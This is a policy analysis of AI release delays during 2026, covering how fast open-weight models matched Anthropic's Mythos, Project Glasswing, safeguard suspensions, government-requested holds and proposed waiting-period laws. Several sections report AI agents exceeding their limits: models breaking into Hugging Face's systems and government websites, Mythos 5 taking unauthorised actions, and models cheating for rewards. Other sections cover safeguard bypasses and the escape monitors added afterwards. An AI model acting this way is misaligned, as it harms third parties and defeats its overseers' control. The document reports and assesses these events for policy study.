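All of these figures measure how long ago the leading models first had the abilities that followers have now. Followers could take much more or less time than that to catch up with today's leader, especially after a sudden jump. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that the leading models made in April 2026.

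### How soon others matched Mythos

That jump began with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April (Chmura, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days later, on 23 April. AISI says that these two models made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen since it began testing in 2023, though it doesn't say that they were equal. By 23 June, a more specialised OpenAI model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was outperforming the newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks (Axios, *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026). A closed rival had therefore caught up within eleven weeks at most, although OpenAI also restricted who could use GPT-5.5-Cyber.

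An open-weight model took a little longer. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, just over four months after Mythos Preview. The company said it would hold back the model's parameters for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A team at Anthropic judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In June, CEPS had treated an open-weight equivalent within 18 months as its pessimistic scenario, but by Anthropic's judgment one arrived about two months later.

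Anthropic competes with Z.ai and may be inclined to stress the dangers of its model. Other tests give a more mixed answer. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives scores for GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 84.5 percent | 83.8 percent |
| ExploitBench (building attacks) | 54.4 percent | 78.0 percent |
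| ExploitGym (attack tasks finished in six hours) | 130 | 247 |

So GLM-5.3 had caught up at finding flaws but was well behind at turning them into attacks. The security firm Irregular found that it could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model but still behind the leaders (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). Counting Barry's six to seven months back from GLM-5.3's release also gives January or February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos.

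Five months is therefore a reasonable estimate of how long it took before anyone could download a model with some of the abilities that had made Anthropic restrict Mythos. Mythos probably kept its lead longer in the most dangerous ability, building complete attacks.

### What a lead of a few months is worth

If a developer holds back a model for a year and someone else releases an open-weight equivalent after five months, the break-even rule implies that the last seven months of delay prevent little further harm, because attackers can use the other model. In cyber security, the open-weight model may do more harm than a careful release of the original would have. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's protected models. Continuing to withhold the better-protected model could then mostly hurt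 defenders by denying them the stronger tool.

Followers can also be cheaper to run. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the older closed models it resembled. The gap in months doesn't capture this difference in cost. An attacker who could afford to use the leading model only occasionally may be able to run the follower many times.

Holding back a model might also change how quickly others catch up. Some developers train their models on the answers of stronger ones, a method known as distillation. They can't do this with a model they can't use, so a restricted release could lengthen the gap. But if a developer announces a new ability, competitors learn from the announcement that it is possible, which could shorten the gap. None of the estimates separates these effects, so a gap measured while most leading models were on sale may be a poor guide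 to the gap after a long hold.

A government rule that covered only the leading developers would have the same limit as a voluntary delay. The White House's voluntary reviews for cyber risk reportedly don't cover open-weight models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Bans in one country don't help much either. Italy banned the app of the Chinese developer DeepSeek within 72 hours of its launch in January 2025, but people could still download the model's parameters, according to CEPS.

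Still, a few months can help if defenders can use the time. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, and the organisations with early access to Mythos found more than 10,000 software flaws. But a flaw remains dangerous until users install the repair. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 a set of Firefox repairs that Mozilla, the browser's maker, had published but not yet sent to users. The model identified the flaw each repair fixed and built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each.

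Slow updates reduce the benefit of defenders' lead. In a made-up example, defenders repair a fifth of the remaining flaws each month, so they have repaired 67 percent when an open-weight model appears after five months. If each repair takes another two months to reach users, only 49 percent of the flaws are fixed for users by then, and the published repairs may help attackers find the others. Faster updates could then protect users more than delaying the open-weight model by another month. The delay would raise the figure to 59 percent, while instant updates would raise it to 67.

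A delay in wider access helps only those who get early access. Amazon, Apple and Nvidia were among those given early access to Mythos, and CEPS points out that companies of that size could already afford good security. Everyone else gets an open-weight model at the same time as attackers do, which is late but still helps some defenders. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach.

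In October 2026, less than two months after GLM-5.3 became available, researchers disclosed so many critical flaws that people began calling the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, sees it as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise, but takes the strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system is working. Disclosures rise when either attackers or defenders find more flaws, so the increase doesn't show whether the months of preparation were enough.

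AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with their safeguards switched off, these two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the leading models, anyone might be able to download a similarly capable model in the first half of 2027.

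## Case reports of AI models held back or released in stages

Whether a few months of delay achieve anything depends on how people use the time. The evidence on this comes from a handful of cases, all but one from 2026, and the companies that decided to wait supplied most of it.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of writing in fairly convincing English. The company feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam, so it at first published only a small version with 124 million parameters. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November. Each stage gave everyone a more capable model, rather than giving more people access to the same one. The weights of all four versions were public, so OpenAI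 couldn't withdraw any of them.

OpenAI spent the nine months comparing the versions, partly with the help of outside researchers. A team at Cornell University had people rate the credibility of each version's text. The average score out of 10 was 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95 percent of the time. Even so, if one article in a hundred were machine-written and the detector wrongly flagged 5 percent of human-written articles, people would have written about five out of six of the articles it flagged.

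By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The danger may never have been large, or the early versions may have been too weak to be worth misusing. Without a comparison, a staged release can't show which explanation is right. In August, two graduate students at Brown University had published a model the same size as the full GPT-2, using about $50,000 worth of computing. So for the last eleven weeks of the delay, OpenAI was withholding a model very similar to one that anyone could already download.

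### Flaws found and fixed while Mythos was restricted

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave only about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The plan was for these partners to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model, while Anthropic built safeguards strong enough for a general release.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports more than 10,000 flaws found by 22 May, all of high or critical severity. Mozilla had the clearest success. While testing the model, it found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic gave no total for how many of the flaws its partners found had been fixed. Finders conventionally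 keep a flaw secret for up to 90 days to give users time to update, so outsiders could not check the partners' results in May.

Open-source software is easier to follow, because Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects itself and publishes a running count. The May figures for reports and fixes come from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November figures from Anthropic (2026):

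| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the AI models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| With a known fix | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws with a known fix | 6 percent | 12 percent |

Anthropic released a version of the model to the public on 9 June. Less than three weeks earlier, only about one in sixteen of the reported open-source flaws had a known fix. Finding flaws had become easy, but people still had to confirm each one, report it and design a fix. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down.

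Another month of restriction would have protected users of open-source software from rather few additional flaws, unless someone had also paid for more people to do the repairs. Known fixes grew by about 100 a month over the period. Even if all 629 were for flaws reported by 22 May, they covered only 39 percent of those reports more than five months later. This figure somewhat understates progress, because some reports were false alarms that needed no repair and Anthropic probably misses some fixes.

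Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on sale, did well by comparison. Companies used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the speed to companies fixing their own code, which meant they didn't have to persuade a volunteer to do it. If so, having someone ready to fix the flaws mattered more than having access to the strongest model.

Outsiders have been harsher. In June the security expert Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks, which is some evidence against this last claim, although carrying out an attack isn't quite the same skill as finding a flaw.

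In November, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counted only 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains why another count reached 629. The lower number counts entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while the higher one includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, even if they never answered the report. Neither includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft quietly fixed in their own products. Dividing by 37,966 is also unfair, because Anthropic hadn't yet told maintainers about most of those candidate flaws.

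A better criticism concerns the quality of the reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Anthropic says 94.2 percent of findings are real, but this figure covers only the 17 percent that outside security firms had reviewed. It also includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. The programme therefore left some of the sorting work to maintainers, who had to check unreviewed reports themselves.

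VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited just two of 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and it takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. That could be right. But the purpose of the programme was to repair flaws before anyone exploited them, so a low number is what success would look like too. (VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, as Cornelißen points out, so it isn't a disinterested judge.)

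### Safeguards, and nineteen days offline

On 2 June Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access. It said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for general release. A week later it released Fable 5 with what it called its strongest safeguards ever. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company had moved from treating the model as too disruptive for any existing safeguard to selling a public version.

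The safeguards may have been nearly ready, since Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on them in the month before launch. But without a pass mark fixed in advance, an outsider couldn't tell whether the safeguards had reached the standard or the standard had dropped.

Much of the protection comes from classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests or answers. Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Like a drug regulator, the company faces a trade-off, because a stricter classifier wrongly approves fewer requests but wrongly refuses more. For Fable 5, Anthropic chose a much wider safety margin than for any earlier model.

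The export controls that took Fable 5 offline on 12 June also applied to Mythos 5, the less restricted version for trusted partners. They covered foreign nationals, and because Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, it cut everyone off. Officials had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got round Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

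Anthropic tested whether this gave attackers anything new. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model tested, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had a strong interest in that result, though other people can repeat the test. If the result is correct, the suspension prevented almost no harm, because attackers could have done the same thing with other models during it.

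Anthropic used the time to build a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Anthropic gives no figure for that increase, so its customers can't judge whether the trade-off was worthwhile. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after nineteen days offline. The suspension probably made the work more urgent, but Anthropic could have built the same classifier with the model still on sale.

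### Thirteen days for GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was offline, the government asked OpenAI to restrict its next model before launch. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, calls this the first such request to an American AI company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that officials would approve access "customer by customer". The request resulted from talks with the White House offices responsible for cyber security and for science and technology policy.

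OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI complied with the government's request because it thought this was the fastest way to a broad release, and because the government was still working out a regular process under a recent executive order. But in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI objected to making such restrictions the default, arguing that they keep the best tools from cyber defenders and others. The Department of Commerce approved a wider release after further testing, according to Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*. OpenAI released all three versions of the model to the public on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began.

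It is hard to say what anyone gained from the staged release. OpenAI spent several weeks attacking and strengthening the model's safeguards, but it did so before the preview. The approval shows that officials were satisfied, but it doesn't show whether they found any problems or whether OpenAI changed anything in response. AISI found that the most powerful version, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt at AISI's hardest simulated network, which gives some support to the decision to release it.

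A test can be worth running even if the product passes. With the figures from the original break-even example, thirteen days of testing would be worth the delay if the product had more than about a 0.4 percent chance of being harmful. This assumes the officials' tests were as good as the ones in the example.

### Training pauses after models escaped their tests

The worst incidents of the summer were unrelated to public release. Several OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test, and in August OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In one, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cyber security test by AISI. Nolan (2026) compares the two responses in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

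Both companies traced part of the problem to reinforcement learning, trial-and-error training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. A model can learn to earn rewards by cheating or by doing damage along the way. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 kept believing it was in a simulation even after it saw evidence that it was connected to the live internet. Redwood Research, a safety group that OpenAI brought in, described OpenAI's models as pursuing a score rather than a long-term plan. Anthropic's models were also running without their normal cyber safeguards as part of the test, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

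OpenAI then added monitoring that should alert its safety staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and stop the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test, ends the task and calls a human. The company also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. Since April it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work, and each team had to meet set security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs.

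That last condition is better than a fixed number of weeks because it ties the end of the delay to the work. The new controls are also concrete enough for an auditor to inspect. Both companies asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review the incidents.

It is less certain whether the controls worked. In late September OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without permission. The August changes may have been inadequate, or the new monitoring may have caught behaviour that OpenAI would previously have missed. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing when each incident happened and how OpenAI discovered it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the pauses were a good first step but that serious preventive controls still seemed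 to be missing.

### Two models held back in September

On 28 September OpenAI said it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

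OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to release the model but held it back because it didn't like the test result. The test could therefore evidently change a decision, which an approval would not have shown. Unfortunately, OpenAI published the pass mark but not the failing score. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, welcomed the decision but noted that the information released didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm.

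OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford had already warned, in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared may not fix the cause. He said OpenAI would therefore need to show that the improvement carries over to other situations. AISI's simulated attacks with GPT-6.2 Astra measured how capable it is, not how well it keeps to what users have authorised, so they don't show whether OpenAI fixed the fault in GPT-6.1.

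Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that two days after OpenAI's announcement, Google said it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for the time being. All three leading American developers had then restricted a model within six months, though this is not evidence that such restrictions work.

### Three separate delays at Anthropic

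On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable" but argued for slowing it down. He also described three delays at his own company, which several news reports ran together:

| What Anthropic delayed | For how long | Its stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Better alignment, and better protection against theft of the model |
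| General release of new frontier models | Until its classifiers improve | Preventing misuse |
| Full use of one frontier model by its own staff | Not stated | More testing, and stronger monitoring and controls |

The six-week delay is to pretraining, the first stage of training, so it affects a model that doesn't exist yet and doesn't determine when Anthropic will release the models it already has. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) opens by describing a six-week pause in releasing the latest model, though it later quotes Amodei on the other two delays. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also presents the delay as a delayed release, but correctly reports that the company had pushed back training. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026)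 and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) correctly describe a delay in training.

Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the pretraining delay and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied by January. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. It had also given outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture access similar to an employee's. These changes could easily matter more than the six-week delay. The company also said it would try a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable.

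Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, instead estimates how long the delay postpones dangerous capabilities. His group's model of AI progress implies a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The model also implies that a 14-day waiting period would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout.

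Both men could be right. A company may lose a good part of its lead by delaying six weeks and still give the world hardly any extra time to prepare. METR has estimated that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if Anthropic stopped all work for six weeks, which it isn't doing, it would still make 92 weeks' worth of progress at last year's pace in the next twelve months.

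A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) questioned whether the pause was a real delay, suggesting that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and planned to use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the public statement were false, an employee would probably expose it. The suspicion is reasonable, because companies keep their training schedules secret and outsiders can't tell when the next run would otherwise have started.

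Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on 19 November, rose about 7 percent at the opening on the day of the announcement and closed up 15.9 percent. Investors may have been reacting to rumours over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, so the rise doesn't prove that caution is profitable. At most, it suggests that investors didn't expect the delay to cost the company much, which is also what its critics think.

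Other critics object to Anthropic's whole strategy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that by racing towards superintelligence, Anthropic encourages its rivals to do the same, and that even the high standards it hopes others will copy are far too low. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared earlier in November that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. If these critics are right, six weeks of better security would be welcome but would leave the main problem unsolved.

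### Which delays led to a checkable improvement

Outsiders can verify some results of these delays much more easily than others:

| Delay | Length | Result | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full GPT-2 | Nearly nine months | Studies of credibility and detection | The published results and the model itself |
| General release of a Mythos-class model | Nine weeks | Repaired flaws and new safeguards | Public repairs, but not most private ones |
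| Fable 5 suspension | 19 days | A classifier against one technique | Whether the technique still works |
| GPT-5.6 | 13 days | Approval after government tests | The approval, but not the reasons |
| OpenAI's August training pause | Two weeks | Faster alerts and automatic stops | Little, without an auditor |
| Anthropic's summer training pause | Several weeks | Blocking of escapes and less internet access | Little, without an auditor |
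| GPT-6.1 Astra | Until a successor came out in November | A model that failed its tests stayed off the market | The successor, but not the failed model |
| Anthropic's next pretraining run | At least six weeks | None reported yet | Nothing yet |

Firefox is the best example of a real improvement, since the repairs are in a product that anyone can inspect. But it doesn't show that restricting Mythos was necessary, because Mozilla would also have had access if Anthropic had sold the model to everyone. The restriction helped only if attackers would otherwise have used Mythos to find and exploit the same flaws before Mozilla repaired them. That is plausible for a model this good at hacking, but nobody observed it.

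The closest thing to a comparison is GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos. If the two were about equally dangerous, attackers who could get past OpenAI's safeguards had a substitute from late April, and restricting Mythos protected people for little more than two weeks. If Mythos was much better at building complete attacks, the restriction gave more protection. Comparing these two models can't settle how much the restriction helped, because they came from different companies and had different safeguards and customers. Hundreds of drug approvals provide enough cases to at least begin answering the equivalent question about drugs.

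Companies also choose what to report. A developer has little reason to announce a month-long pause that produced no fix, and one that doesn't pause announces nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their summer pauses after incidents that had involved other organisations, which would have made it difficult to stay silent. The list is therefore probably missing undisclosed delays, both those that worked and those that achieved nothing.

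Delays that ended when the company met a condition look better than those that ended on a set date, although in nearly every case the company itself decided whether it had met the condition. Anthropic's pretraining delay should test this in January. The company says it is waiting for a higher standard of security and alignment. Evaluators who already have access to its offices and systems could report what the standard was, how far short the company fell in November and what changed.

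## Proposed AI release rules tested against the drug and utility records

In nearly all cases so far, the company that held back a model also decided when to release it. Several proposals would give that decision to a government agency or set the length of the delay by law. These proposals share features with drug approval and utility regulation, so the records from those fields offer some guidance about which designs would work.

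### The American order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order mainly about cyber security. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which AI models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order expressly creates no licence or permit.

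Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House National Economic Council, had suggested licensing AI models much as the FDA approves medicines. The technology industry and other parts of the White House objected, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. A draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Just Security argues that the president couldn't lawfully have required permits without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. But NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that a compulsory system would need a government test for dangerous abilities, which the order sets up.

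The public may wait much longer than 30 days. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the government gets access before a limited release to partners, and that the order sets no length for the partner stage. If a model spent 30 days with the government and then nine weeks with partners, as the first Mythos-class model did, the public would get it after about three months.

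The word "voluntary" soon looked doubtful. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls to take Fable 5 offline, and two weeks later OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Altman announced the restriction publicly as "bad news". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* both describe the result as licensing in practice, though the two groups are at opposite ends of American politics. Levi and colleagues warn that companies that refuse to take part could also be at a disadvantage when competing for government contracts.

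These early cases don't show how the voluntary framework works, because officials only finished it in August. They presented it to more than ten companies on 4 August. 高 (2026) reports in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the framework covers only closed models and that officials said they wouldn't ask for tests of open-weight models for the time being. The White House didn't publish the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and who has seen it.

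The secrecy also makes the rule hard to evaluate. Researchers knew the FDA's target dates and approval dates, so they could see that drug approvals bunch before deadlines. Nobody outside government could check AI reviews for the same pattern without similar records. Tech Policy Press reasonably suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a threshold of computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the rule applies to them.

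In September, six companies signed a separate set of voluntary safety commitments, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The commitments don't replace the framework or settle how long to delay a model's release.

### Amodei's waiting period and Third Way's vetting

Amodei's November essay outlines a law that would cover companies' internal work with a model as well as its sale. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it themselves. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and independent evaluators would work inside each company. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block its training, internal use or release.

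The law would also make a company wait before using a much more capable new model to help build later ones. In a passage Lifland quotes, Amodei suggests starting with a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. The wait is meant to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without people understanding or intervening. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

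This waiting period restricts the company's own researchers, who would have to keep using the previous model. Unlike the June order, it needn't keep the new model from customers.

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could use the extra time to study how this happens and how to prevent it. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom similarly assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers can study the dangerous system itself.

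*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), from the think tank Third Way, proposes a system closer to drug approval. Congress would require an independent evaluation of every new frontier model and keep any model that fails off the market. Defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first. Decisions to block or release a model would be time-limited and as reversible as possible.

Either CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, or licensed private auditors could do the vetting. Sexton worries that a government agency would be slow, and cites a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in June 2026 after years of use in Europe and Asia. The FDA's review of a finished drug application is a fairer comparison, but a ten-month review would still be longer than most estimates of how far open-weight models trail the leading models.

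Funding would probably matter more than the choice of agency. CAISI has a budget of $15 million, and Sexton wants at least $100 million. Compulsory vetting by an understaffed agency would probably create a queue like the FDA's before 1992.

Private auditors might work faster, but the companies they audit would pay them. Drug companies also pay the FDA for reviews, and Olson found that this made little difference to safety once she accounted for review speed. That is only partly reassuring, because drug companies can't switch to a more lenient regulator. If AI developers could choose their auditor, each auditor would have a reason to be lenient.

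Sexton also finds a gap in the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. But the bill doesn't require anyone to decide before release whether the model should go out.

| Rule | What has to wait | Length | What ends the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | Release to trusted partners | Up to 30 days, voluntary | The date |
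| Amodei's proposed law | Using a new model to build later ones | 60–90 days at first | The date, unless an agency extends it |
| Anthropic's experiment | Using a new model to build later ones | 14 days | The date |
| Third Way's proposal | Public release | Not fixed | A decision that the model is safe |

### Whether each stage of a release is useful

A staged release is better than a plain delay only if someone learns something or improves defences at each stage. Under the June order, the government could use its stage to learn how good a model is at hacking. In the original break-even example, 30 days of testing are worthwhile if the tests catch at least 10 percent of harmful products, while 90 days are worthwhile if they catch at least about 29 percent. If only one product in a hundred is harmful, even 30 days are worthwhile only if the tests catch about half of the harmful products.

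The delay could do less harm than this if the government ran its tests while the developer ran its own. OpenAI spent several weeks strengthening GPT-5.6's safeguards before the preview began, and officials could have tested the model during that time. The order would make this easier because it allows developers to approach the government while a model is still in development.

But testing is useful only if someone acts on the results. The order sets no pass mark for release, and officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". A developer can't easily fix a fault if it never learns which test its model did badly on.

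The partner stage can improve defences, as it did for Firefox, but most of the open-source flaws reported under Project Glasswing still had no known fix in November. The order sets up a clearinghouse in which government and industry confirm flaws, decide which to repair first and distribute the repairs. Repair is the right bottleneck to work on, although volunteers who maintain software will still need time or money to do it. The order also tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, since these kinds of defenders were the least likely to have early access to Mythos.

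Partners can also find faults in the model itself. If 150 organisations each make 10,000 requests a day for 30 days, they make 45 million requests in total. A fault that occurs once in ten million requests would have about a 99 percent chance of appearing at least once if the requests are varied enough, though someone would still have to notice it. A drug trial with 3,000 patients can't detect anything nearly so rare. However, vetted partners don't behave like criminals, so a partner stage without reported problems is only weak evidence that the model would withstand deliberate misuse.

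Under accelerated approval, a drug company may put off the next step if nobody enforces it. In a trusted-access stage, the developer wants to reach more customers, but its partners benefit from having a model their competitors lack, and officials may see little reason to hurry. The stage could therefore continue after it has stopped producing useful repairs.

A written plan would reduce this risk. Before each stage, the developer and the regulator could agree on what they hope to find or repair, who will do it and when they will decide about the next stage. They would also need to agree on what happens if nobody decides in time. When the regulator missed its deadline, a drug could go on sale under the 1938 drug law but stayed off the market under the 1962 law. Moving to the next stage by default is more reasonable for a closed model that the company can withdraw. For an open-weight model,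 the default should be to wait, since nobody can undo the release.

By that reasoning, it is odd for the White House to leave out open-weight models. Officials may think testing American ones would achieve little while Chinese developers release similar models. That could be true of most models, but it would not justify exempting an American open-weight model that was ahead of every rival.

### What a fixed waiting period achieves

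Amodei's waiting period would delay AI progress by less than the length of the wait. Suppose the next model requires 12 months of research without AI help. The company's current model doubles its researchers' speed, and its new one would triple it. With the new model, the work takes four months. If the researchers must wait two months before using it, they complete four of the 12 months of work with the current model and the remaining eight in another 2.7 months. The total is 4.7 months, so the two-month wait delays the next model by about three weeks.

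If the new model made the researchers ten times as fast, the same wait would set them back about seven weeks. The rule is therefore strongest when a model is a very large improvement on the last one. That suits the rule's purpose, which Amodei compares to that of a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

These losses add up over several generations of models. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day rule would postpone superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day rule by 37 days. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both estimates use the takeoff model built by Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, so they don't independently confirm each other.

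For these figures, Lifland also assumes that the rule applies to every small improvement from January 2027. Amodei's wording would limit it to models with "significantly greater capabilities". A developer might avoid the rule by making five improvements in a row, each too small to trigger a waiting period. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a full waiting period.

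The developer could also dispute when the wait begins. Anthropic counts its 14 days from the end of training, but companies often keep adjusting a model after its main training. Restarting the wait after every adjustment might keep the model from ever becoming available to researchers, but never restarting it would let a company declare the training finished early and make important changes during the wait.

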